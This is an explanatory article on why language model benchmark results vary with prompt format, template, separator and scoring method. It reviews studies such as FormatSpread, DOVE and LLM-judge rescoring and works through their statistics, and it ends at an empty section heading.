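# Distribution shift and instruction-format discrepancies as causes of inconsistent language model results across benchmarks

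## What does it mean for a model to answer a benchmark inconsistently?

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known correct answers, to measure what language models can do and to rank them. This makes sense only if a score depends mainly on the model's ability and hardly at all on how the question is presented. But presentation often matters a good deal. A model can answer a question correctly in one prompt and incorrectly in another that asks the same thing, and two benchmarks of the same skill can rank the same models differently. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports gaps of up to 76 percentage points in one model's accuracy between prompt formats with the same meaning.

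Researchers have proposed two causes of inconsistent benchmark results. One is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and those in the test. The other is an instruction-format discrepancy, where the test instructions differ from the training instructions in wording, layout or required output.

### From item to score

An item is a single question or task, not including the prompt that presents it. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, contains 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a standard for running such benchmarks, gives one of ARC's easier items as an example: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the correct answer is iron.

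A language model takes a string of text, so the tester has to insert the item into a prompt template, the fixed text and layout that surround it. Here is a template with labelled options:

```
Question: Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
Choices:
A. basalt
B. iron
C. magma
D. quartz
Answer:
```

A cloze template leaves the options out:

```
Question: Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?
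Answer:
```

And a template for a chat model states the task as an instruction:

```
Answer the multiple choice question below. Reply with one line only,
in the form "ANSWER: LETTER", where LETTER is A, B, C or D.
```

Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?

Options:
A) basalt
B) iron
C) magma
D) quartz
```

All three have counterparts in real evaluation code. The "Choices:" line comes from a 2023 version of a widely used program by the research group EleutherAI. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares that version with two other programs for the same benchmark. The cloze layout comes from *OLMES* and makes this item read oddly because no list of materials follows. The chat version shortens the template in Inspect Evals' *ARC*, part of a public collection of ready-made benchmarks.

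A template's format consists of the features that can vary without changing the task, such as separators, casing, option labels and layout. A person reads "A." and "A)" as the same label, but a model receives the text as tokens, which are words or fragments, and small edits change them. Most tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, encode a letter at the start of a line differently from the same letter after a space. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before every option label, so that the "A" in the list and the "A" in the answer become the same token.

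The prompt may contain only the test item (zero-shot) or begin with a few solved examples, often five (few-shot). Gu and colleagues choose their examples by hand to balance the letters of the correct answers, because four A's and one B might teach the model to favour A. The examples normally share the test item's template. In the notation of Sclar and colleagues, a format *p* applies to every example *D*₁ to *D*ₙ and to the item *D*ₙ₊₁, so changing one separator changes it in n + 1 places.

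The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token. The tester can read those probabilities directly or let the model generate a response one token at a time, either taking the likeliest token at each step or picking one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A scoring rule then marks the output right or wrong.

In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options with labels, and the model is scored on the label it picks. Some implementations compare only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, while others look for the right letter in whatever the model generates. Hugging Face gives an example in which the correct letter is more probable than the other three, but the most probable token overall is "Zygote", so the model gets the point only under the first method.

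Cloze scoring computes the model's probability for the text of each option as a continuation of the prompt, without showing the model the list of options, and picks the most probable one. This tends to put long answers at a disadvantage, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose one option has four tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another is a single token with probability 0.1. The products are 0.0625 and 0.1, so the short option wins. Dividing the logarithm of each product by the number of tokens gives −0.69 for the long option and −2.30 for the short one, so the long option wins. Gu and colleagues describe this correction, a similar one that divides by the number of characters, and a third that divides the probability of an answer given the question by its probability after only the word "Answer:".

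An LLM judge is a second language model that decides whether a response matches the reference answer in meaning. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives the question, the correct answer and the response. The method suits free text, where "the core is mostly iron" should earn the same credit as "B" when B is the matching option.

The last step is to average the results, usually by taking the share of items correct. On MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, a tester can average over the questions or over the subjects. The average also has statistical error because the number of items is finite. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000)).

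### Instruction tuning and distribution shift

A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further on instructions paired with good responses, and developers often add reinforcement learning, which rewards the responses that people or automatic checks prefer. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the main ways models learn to follow instructions. Hua and colleagues point out that well-known instruction collections contain many tasks in many templates, so tuned models should tolerate a new template, and they find reports that tuned models don't counterintuitive. But every collection has a finite number of templates, and a benchmark's template may resemble none of them, so whether a tuned model tolerates it has to be tested.

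Distribution shift has a standard definition. Let x be an input and y its correct output. Their joint distribution factors as

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

The case that matters here is the one in which

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x).

Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons, where a cat should still be labeled a cat. In other cases P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input can have a different correct answer. The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software but praise in a review of mascara, so a model that receives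 only the phrase cannot be right about both.

For a language model, x is the whole prompt, which combines an item q with a template t, so that x = t(q). If testers choose the item and template independently, P(q) and P(t) determine the distribution of prompts. Either can change alone, and either change satisfies the definition. For example, P(t) changes when a model trained on lettered options is tested with the cloze template, while P(q) changes when a model trained on school science is tested on clinical calculations in a familiar template.

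The correct string differs between the templates above ("B", "iron", "ANSWER: B"), but this does not have to mean that P(y | x) has changed, because the prompt indicates the form of the answer through an instruction, a list of labels or solved examples. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* makes the general point that adding such indicators to the input turns a shift in the answers into a shift in the inputs. The argument is weaker when the prompt leaves the required form unclear, and a "wrong" answer may then be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous request.

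An instruction-format discrepancy is one kind of distribution shift, so the two proposed causes overlap. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests both format changes and task changes as distribution shifts. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) counts even a change in the requested labels, from "positive" or "negative" to "good" or "bad", as a prompt distribution shift. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) includes unfamiliar vocabulary, styles and structures under covariate shift. The useful question is therefore whether the template or the item changed, and how much each change lowers the score.

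Developers of large models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot check whether P_train(x) and P_test(x) differ. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the term "assumed shift" for studies that take the difference for granted. A format that is missing from the instruction-tuning data may also have been common in the pretraining web text, so researchers have to specify which of the two they are measuring against.

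### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The most direct way to test for an instruction-format discrepancy is to check whether a model does worse on templates unlike those in its instruction tuning. This requires knowing or controlling the tuning data.

Much more often, researchers compare one test format with another, holding the model and the items fixed. Sclar and colleagues do this with a small grammar of formats. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptive words, such as "Question", and differ only in separators, spacing, casing and the numbering of options. For a set of equivalent formats p₁ to pₙ and an accuracy measure m on a dataset D, the spread is

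max m(pᵢ, D) − min m(pᵢ, D),

the best score minus the worst. Exact accuracies can only give a larger spread as the tester tries more formats, so a figure from ten formats is a floor for the whole set. A large spread establishes that format matters to the model. It leaves open whether familiarity is the reason, since both the best and the worst format may have been common in training, or neither.

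The remaining comparison is between different populations of questions or users, such as algebra and clinical arithmetic, or last year's users and this year's. For instance, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) divides real user prompts by period, user group and region, and defines the shift relative to the prompts used in instruction tuning. In this comparison the items themselves change, and format can change with them, because people who write about different things may also phrase their requests differently.

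### Flips, scores and rankings

"Inconsistent" can describe a model's answer to an item, its score or its ranking. The answer is inconsistent if it changes between two prompts, the score if the model's average over the benchmark changes, and the ranking if a model that was ahead of another falls behind it.

Flips need not move the score. Take ten items and two templates:

| | Items 1–3 | Items 4–7 | Items 8–10 | Score |
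|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | right | right | wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Template 2 | wrong | right | right | 7 of 10 |

If three of ten items change from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, six items have flipped but the average score is the same. More generally, if a share g of the items changes from wrong to right and a share l from right to wrong, the score changes by g − l, while the share that flips is g + l. The change in score can therefore never exceed the flip rate and may be much smaller. For this reason, *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) uses both the average change over items and the average absolute change. Neither measure captures a switch from one wrong answer to another. Stability also does not imply accuracy, because an item on which a model always picks the same wrong answer does not flip, as *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) notes.

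A score can move without disturbing the order. If a new template takes one model from 80% to 70% and another from 70% to 60%, both have lost ten points and the first is still ahead. The usual measure of rank agreement is Spearman's correlation. For K models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two conditions. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With four models, a single swap of neighbours already lowers ρ to 0.8, so correlations over a handful of models are coarse.

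On a fixed set of items, the ranking of models can change only if some model's score changes, which requires at least one of its answers to switch between right and wrong. This does not hold across different benchmarks. One model may know more law and another more medicine, and the two will swap places between a legal and a medical test even if each always gives the same answer to the same question.

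### The causal claim and its rivals

The causal claim is that a model's results vary because some test prompts differ from its training data in format or content, so the model shows an ability on one prompt but not on another. If so, scores should drop more as prompts differ more from the training data, and the drop should shrink when developers add the missing formats or topics to the training data and change nothing else. Three other causes can produce the same inconsistent results.

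Scoring errors are the simplest cause of inconsistent results. Suppose the correct option is B, iron, and the model replies to the chat template with "Iron, because the core is metallic". A rule that searches for "ANSWER: B" gives no credit, although the model plainly has the answer. Scoring the saved responses again by another method can reveal this error. If the gap between formats disappears, the model's knowledge did not cause it, though ignoring the required format may still count as a failure, depending on what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

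Random sampling makes a model's answers differ even when the prompt stays the same. To estimate how much of the apparent instability comes from sampling, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly draw mock "before" and "after" groups from responses to the same prompt. Any average absolute change between these groups is noise, so they subtract it from the change they observe when the prompt differs.

Real differences in difficulty are harder to remove. A model that can see four options can rule some out, so the labelled template may be easier than the cloze template even if both are equally familiar. New questions may also be harder whatever a model was trained on. Seegmiller and Preum control for difficulty by training a comparison model from the same base with the same procedure, but on prompts from the target population, and having both models answer the same new prompts. The difficulty is then equal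 for both, so a consistent advantage for the comparison model points to the training data.

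## How far do scores move when only the prompt's format changes?

Sclar and colleagues measured the effect of format alone with FormatSpread, a program they released in 2023. It generates prompt formats with the same meaning, then searches for the best and worst without running every format on every item.

### How FormatSpread works

The program's grammar builds a format out of fields. A field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A casing rule can turn the descriptor into "PASSAGE" or "passage", and a further string, such as a line break or a comma, joins one field to the next. Here are three formats for one task:

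```
Passage: <text>
Answer: <text>

PASSAGE <text> || ANSWER <text>

passage:: <text> , answer:: <text>
```

A separate rule for lists of options adds a numbering scheme (capital or small letters, digits or Roman numerals) and punctuation for each label, so the first option can appear as "(A)", "[a]", "i." or "<1>".

The three formats above are equivalent because their descriptors use the same words. Replacing "Passage" with "Text" would break the equivalence, although few people would see a difference in meaning. Sclar and colleagues chose this strict definition so that nobody could attribute a change in accuracy to a change in meaning. They also added restrictions to keep the formats natural. A line break can follow a descriptor only if line breaks also separate the fields, and if the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction must change to match. Some of the resulting formats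 still look odd, such as those with double or triple colons.

Running 320 formats on 2,500 items would take 800,000 evaluations for a single task. FormatSpread avoids most of them by treating the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces many slot machines with unknown payouts and must choose which to play next. Each format is a machine, and playing it means testing that format on a small batch of new items and counting the correct answers.

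The program chooses its plays by Thompson sampling. For every format it keeps a Beta distribution, which describes the accuracies that are still plausible given the results so far. After S correct answers on N items, this is

Beta(α + S, β + N − S),

where β starts at 5 and α normally starts at the value that makes the mean, α / (α + β), equal to the accuracy of the task's original format. In each round the program draws one random number from every format's distribution, runs the format with the highest draw on the next batch, and updates that format's counts. A format with few results has a wide distribution and so gets a high draw now and then, which earns it another try. One that has done badly on many items almost never does. Half the budget goes to finding the best format. The other half goes to finding the worst, by the same method with the lowest draw in place of the highest, and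 this second search starts from the counts that the first has already collected.

With 40,000 evaluations, 5% of the 800,000, the estimated spread was within 2 points of the true spread. In another comparison, with 51,200 evaluations, Thompson sampling came within 1 point, while dividing the evaluations equally among the formats came within 4.

### Results for the models of 2023

Sclar and colleagues used 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with human-written instructions. They tested LLaMA-2 at three sizes, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and GPT-3.5. In the main experiment, each task had ten randomly chosen formats. Each prompt contained one or five solved examples, always the same ones in the same order.

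The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. In a fifth of the tasks, it was at least 15 points for every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest spread was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread. The main results for the open models count the valid answer with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model could not lose credit for laying out its reply in an unexpected way.

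One of the tasks gives the model a short passage and asks whether it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. With "passage:" and "answer:" as the descriptors, accuracy was 4.3%. Without the two colons, it was 82.6%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the colons probably pushed the model towards particular wrong categories. The direction of the effect also depended on the scoring method. When Sclar and colleagues instead matched the start of the generated text against the correct answer, the version with colons scored 61.2% and the version without them scored 33.2%.

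They then searched 320 formats with the two models that were most expensive to run. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6, above the better-known 76. The scoring differed because OpenAI's interface did not give access to the full probabilities, so GPT-3.5's replies had to be matched as text. But text matching produced larger spreads in the open models, with medians from 12 to 28 points, so GPT-3.5 was probably the steadier of the two.

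No simple rule predicted which formats would work. In a larger run with LLaMA-2-7B, covering 500 formats on 31 tasks, the separator after the descriptor made a strong difference by itself in 22% of tasks, the numbering scheme in 10%, and casing in none. Sclar and colleagues also took chains of three formats, each one small edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in about a third of cases, which is what a random order would give. Some of that disorder may be noise, since each accuracy came from only 250 items, but the result suggests that a tester cannot reliably improve a format through a series of small edits.

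The format also affects the model's internal representation of the prompt. A classifier using LLaMA-2-7B's representation just before the first output token could identify which of ten formats the prompt had with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks. Spreads tended to be larger on tasks where the formats were easier to separate using these representations (a moderate correlation of 0.42).

### When a new format reverses the order of two models

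Sclar and colleagues computed how often a model that beats another by at least 2 points under one prompt format would lose by at least 2 points if both were given a different format. The probability was 0.141, or about one in seven, for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 0.140 for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B.

To check that these reversals were not just noise, they used McNemar's test, which suits two models that answer the same items. It ignores every item that both get right or both get wrong. If b items go only to the first model and c only to the second, the test statistic is

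(b − c)² / (b + c).

With 1,000 items, b = 120 and c = 80, the first model leads by 4 points and the statistic is 8. Chance alone would produce a lead that large in that direction about twice in a thousand tests. In 76% of the reversals between the two larger LLaMA models, each model's lead under the format that favored it was significant at the 5% level. For LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, the figure was 47%. In such cases, two researchers who each tried only one of the two formats would have published opposite results, both statistically significant.

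### Why the maximum is a poor summary

The 76-point figure that most people remember from this work is the gap between the best and worst formats on the most sensitive task, for one of the most sensitive models. It is a poor guide to what happens when someone picks a reasonable format and runs a benchmark. The standard deviation over formats is more useful for that purpose, and it was about 4 points on the median task in the 500-format run. This is still large compared with the gaps between adjacent entries on many leaderboards.

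The spreads from ten formats are also lower bounds. Sclar and colleagues estimate that testing twenty formats instead of ten would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Spreads from ten formats and from 320 are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

Measurement error, by contrast, inflates the spread between formats. If ten formats were equally good, and a tester ran each on its own sample of 1,000 items at a true accuracy of 80%, the measured spread would still average almost 4 points, because it is the gap between the luckiest and unluckiest formats. Using the same items for every format, as Sclar and colleagues do, removes only part of this error. A spread of 3 or 4 points is therefore weak evidence that format matters, but item sampling cannot explain a spread of 30 points.

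### One character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed even less than FormatSpread does. They kept the whole prompt fixed except for the character that separates one solved example from the next, and tried 30 of these: the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. The models, all instruction-tuned, date from 2024. The spreads, in percentage points, were:

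| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

People usually quote the MMLU column, where scores differ by up to about 30 points. But the same models with the same separators moved far less on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, so the size of the effect depends on the combination of model and benchmark. Some of the larger spreads come from a single character. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, is between 79% and 81.4% with 29 of the separators but falls to 65% with the question mark. GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, 45.6 points, which would have been under 18 without the question mark and the colon. Part of its drop may be a scoring error, because for this model Su and colleagues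 had to extract the answer letter from generated text with a search pattern, after their first pattern had failed.

In their full MMLU results, Qwen2.5-7B leads Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B under 25 of the 30 separators, and Gemma-2-9B leads under the other five. Llama-3.1-8B never leads when all three models have the same separator. Their claim that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead therefore holds for Llama-3.1-8B only if a tester gives the other two models a different separator, which is less likely to happen by accident than choosing an unlucky format for all three.

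One reason a single character can matter so much is that an unusual separator makes the prompt harder to read. A question mark or closing bracket between two examples could belong to the text of either. When Su and colleagues added a line naming the separator, average accuracy rose for every model and benchmark they tried this on, including from 52.2% to 77.8% for Llama-3.1-70B on CommonsenseQA. So part of the loss comes from ambiguity, which is a somewhat different problem from sensitivity to meaningless detail. They also looked at a task in which the model has to find a key in a list and return its value. Llama-3.1-8B's attention scores for the correct key were 25% higher with a line break between entries than with a space.

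Sensitivity to the choice of separator isn't universal. After ordinary fine-tuning on a public set of instructions, Llama-3.2-3B scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU with all 30 separators. *PromptPrism* (2025) reports no statistically significant difference among five separators for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Changing several features at once

Neither of these experiments shows how different features of a prompt combine. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied five features jointly: six ways of labelling the options, seven separators between options, six orders of the options, thirteen wordings of the instruction, and either zero or five solved examples. This gives 6,552 versions of every item. *DOVE* tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, an OLMo model and Mistral-7B on 100 items from each of 78 datasets, and published about 250 million answers.

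Only the labels and separators are strictly format. In the paper, OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, ranges from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. A tendency to choose options in certain positions may explain more of that range than punctuation does. One of the six orders puts the correct option first in every item. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order and close to zero with an order that never put the correct option first, regardless of its ability.

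Habba and colleagues isolated each prompt feature by averaging accuracy over all the others, and found that each still affected accuracy by itself. For Mistral-7B, changing the wording moved average accuracy by 8 points, close to the typical spread that Sclar and colleagues found for format. Following earlier work by Mizrahi and colleagues, they also compared accuracy on the standard prompt with the average over all prompts. Mistral-7B scored more than one standard deviation higher with the standard prompt in 35 of MMLU's 57 subjects. A published score from the standard prompt would therefore tend to be higher than this model's score with an arbitrary prompt.

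Including solved examples in the prompt made the models' accuracy steadier, but it still varied by more than 20 points across prompt versions on every dataset plotted. For some items, the version made no difference because a model was always right or always wrong.

Habba and colleagues also tested ways of choosing a good prompt from a limited number of trials. Choosing each feature separately, such as the label style or the separator, gave better prompts than keeping the best complete prompt seen so far. This seems to conflict with Sclar and colleagues' finding that individual features predict little, probably because they looked at one task at a time, while averaging over 78 datasets reveals small preferences that hold across many tasks.

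### Plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON

Developers who build products on language models face a coarser choice, whether to write the whole prompt as ordinary text or in a structured notation. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compares the same prompts written in plain text, in Markdown (headings and bullet points), and in YAML and JSON, two notations for structured data, on two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4, all from 2023. The paper's sample prompts also differ slightly in wording, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of format.

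On MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON prompts and 50.0% with Markdown prompts, while the newer GPT-4 version scored higher with Markdown (81.2%) than with JSON (73.9%). The largest gap was on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the older GPT-4 version solved 76.2% with plain text and 22.0% with JSON. He et al. read the outputs and found that with JSON the model usually wrote out its reasoning and then stopped before writing any code. A user would have received no program in those cases, but the low score isn't evidence that the model programs worse when the prompt is in JSON.

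They also report that only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers on MMLU were identical between Markdown and JSON. This figure can hardly reflect only which options the model chose, and presumably also counts differences in how it wrote the same choice. The model got half of the questions right with one format and 60% with the other, so even two unrelated sets of answers with those scores would agree on the correct option for 30% of questions.

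Changing the required output format produces still larger gaps. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, compared five ways of asking for an answer, including plain text, strict JSON and text between markers, on seven benchmarks. The four models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The average gap between the best and worst formats was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 for Phi-4. Phi-4 put a code marker in front of the answer in 85% of its replies to the JSON request, and the scoring program could read fewer than 3% of its replies. Mehta also cut off every reply after 24 tokens, even when the prompt asked for reasoning first. Much of the gap comes from failure to give the answer in the required form, and Hua and colleagues argue that the scoring rule creates much of the sensitivity that researchers attribute to models.

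### Tests of newer models

All the results so far concern models from 2024 or earlier. Few researchers have published format-only tests of models released in 2026. The most careful study, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the slightly older Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. A program generated a catalogue of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so the facts could not have appeared in any model's training data. The program printed the catalogue as plain text, Markdown, prose and tables, and the models answered questions from it.

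Up to about 64,000 tokens of catalogue, every model recalled 98% to 100% of the facts in every format, but differences appeared at greater lengths. With 128,000 tokens, near its context limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of the questions correctly from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other formats. Plain text was the shortest of the four formats, so length does not explain its lower score. Claude Sonnet 5 had a spread of 12 points at 256,000 tokens and 20 points at 512,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash had spreads of 5 and 7 points, which are too small to mean much with only 20 questions, each asked three times. Some of Sonnet 5's spread came from refusals. At the greatest length, three quarters of its wrong answers with Markdown were statements that the information was insufficient.

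In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models between 10 and 160 rules to follow while writing a short essay. Scores with Markdown and plain text mostly differed by a few points or less. But with 80 rules, the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash followed was 11 points lower when the rules were written as prose and 15 points lower when they were in a table. The other four models showed no such drop. Gemini's failed replies often contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its own checking of the rules.

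These results suggest that recent models handle ordinary short prompts about equally well in any clean layout, and that format begins to matter when a task is near the limit of a model's ability. They don't show whether this holds for benchmarks, because recalling a stated fact from a short text is so easy that format could hardly lower scores. The evidence from harder tasks gives more reason for concern, though it mixes format with other changes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with the benchmark's standard few-shot prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. On one task, GPT-5.4 reached 93% with a simpler prompt that had no examples. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) mentions swings of up to 15 points in early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models when the wording of the prompt changed,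 and *Brittlebench* (2026) finds that some prompt changes lower Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy about as much as they lower that of open models.

### Do good formats carry over from one model to another?

The format that works better for one model often works worse for another, so testers can't expect to remove most of the problem by agreeing on a single format. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of formats to see whether the better one for one model was also better for another. For LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, from the same family, the order was the same for 57% of pairs, against 50% by chance. The figure was 56% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, and 61% for Falcon-7B and its own instruction-tuned version. Many of these pairs must have differed by very little, and noise would pull the figures towards 50%, but a strong tendency for the same formats to work better across models would still have shown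 up.

He et al. found that closely related models agreed more on which formats worked best. For each model, they collected the formats statistically tied for best, then divided the number of formats two models shared by the number that appeared in either set. This ratio was often below 0.2 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With only four formats, one shared best format would give a ratio of at least 0.25, so a ratio below 0.2 on a task means the models shared none. The ratio was above 0.7 between the two versions of GPT-3.5, which differ mainly in how much text they accept.

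The line break and the exclamation mark worked well as separators for most of the models Su and colleagues tested. The line break is also by far the most common separator in the instruction data they examined. That fits the idea that models perform best with formats they were trained on, although the researchers did not vary the training data to test this. The exclamation mark's results have no such obvious explanation, and it was one of the worst separators for GPT-4o.

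The newer results give no sign that models are converging on a common format. In Eliav's test, plain text was the worst format for Claude Haiku 4.5 at 128,000 tokens and the best for Claude Sonnet 5 at 512,000. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), which tests models on calculating flows in an electrical grid, found different best formats for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's average error tripled between its best format and its worst, while Claude's barely changed. Using the same format for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since the format may suit one model and lower another's score by several points.

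## How much of the inconsistency comes from the way answers are scored?

Rigid scoring marks a correct answer wrong when a new format changes its wording, and Hua and colleagues blame this for much of the sensitivity that earlier experiments found. One of their examples comes from NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, where replies are usually scored by how many words they share with the reference answer. The reply "Fifty years" gets only half credit if the reference is "50 years".

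### Twelve templates, scored in two ways

Hua and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and three were proprietary (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA (elementary science) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) are multiple-choice benchmarks, while NarrativeQA, MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions) require free-form answers.

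Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates. The multiple-choice templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the form of the answer. In one, the model had to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", while another numbered the options from 1 to 4 and ended with "Response:". The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not have caused differences in their answers.

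The researchers then scored the results by rules and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the rule-based method compared the model's probabilities for the options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a percentage point. The rank agreement between templates, averaged over all pairs, also rose:

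| Benchmark | Rules, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last column overstates how stable the rankings are among similar models. On ARC-Challenge, all three proprietary models scored above all four open ones, and a gap like that raises the correlation even if the order within each group changes. The fair comparison is between the first two columns. On GPQA Diamond, the order of the four open models still depends quite a lot on the template, even when the judge scores the answers.

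On MATH, rank agreement was 0.96 under both methods. The rule-based scorer extracts the final answer and uses algebra software to check whether it is equivalent to the reference, so it accepts different ways of writing the same number or expression. Rules can therefore work as well as a judge if they suit the type of answer being scored.

The multiple-choice results need a different explanation from the "fifty years" example, because the judge scores the model's written reply and the probability method ignores it. After a prompt that asks for "I have chosen option B", the model will probably begin with "I", so the label probabilities at that point may be a poor guide to the option it would go on to name. *My Answer is C* (2024) had already found that first-token probabilities often misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write, and that they are more sensitive to the prompt format than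 the written answers are. *Look at the Text* (2024) found the written answers more robust, except in Mistral, where the first token usually matched the written answer and the two methods were about equally robust.

This matters for the FormatSpread results because Sclar and colleagues also used probabilities for their main figures. When Hua and colleagues scored Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from the same generation, with the judge, its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. The spreads in FormatSpread might shrink less, because its prompts included solved examples, which show the model what form the answer should take.

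### Answers that flip behind a stable average

A small standard deviation doesn't prove that a judge is marking correctly, since a judge that accepted every reply would give every template 100%. Hua and colleagues therefore had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice benchmarks and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others. The judge's agreement with the students' majority verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.92 overall and at least 0.98 on the multiple-choice benchmarks. It was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students' agreement with one another was not much higher.

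The students' marks also allow a stricter test, which is whether a model's answers to a question were all right or all wrong across the 12 templates. They were for 73% of questions overall, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability, but on GPQA Diamond, whether the answer was right depended on the template for nearly half of the questions, even though the average score hardly changed.

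One deviating template out of twelve is enough to put a question in that half, so two templates picked at random disagree much less often. If exactly one template deviated on each of these questions, a random pair would disagree on a sixth of them, or 8% of all questions. An upper limit follows from the agreement coefficient that the paper reports across templates, which is Fleiss' kappa (κ). For right-or-wrong marks, the average disagreement between two templates is

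D = (1 − κ) · 2p(1 − p),

where p is the share of answers that are correct. The term 2p(1 − p) is never more than 0.5, and κ was 0.67 on GPQA Diamond, so D is at most about 16%. Two templates therefore disagreed on between 8% and 16% of the questions, and most of those changes must have cancelled out.

Pure guessing would produce far more flips. A model that picked one of four options at random for each template would get the same mark with all 12 on only about 3% of questions. Gemma-2 probably had a firm answer to many questions and a weak preference on others, which a change in the labels or wording could overturn. On MATH, the solved examples changed along with the template, so some of the flips may come from the examples.

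Scoring with the judge therefore removes most of the variation in average scores on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Some individual answers still depend on the prompt, which matters a good deal to someone who asks a question once, though little for a leaderboard.

### When the program cannot read the reply

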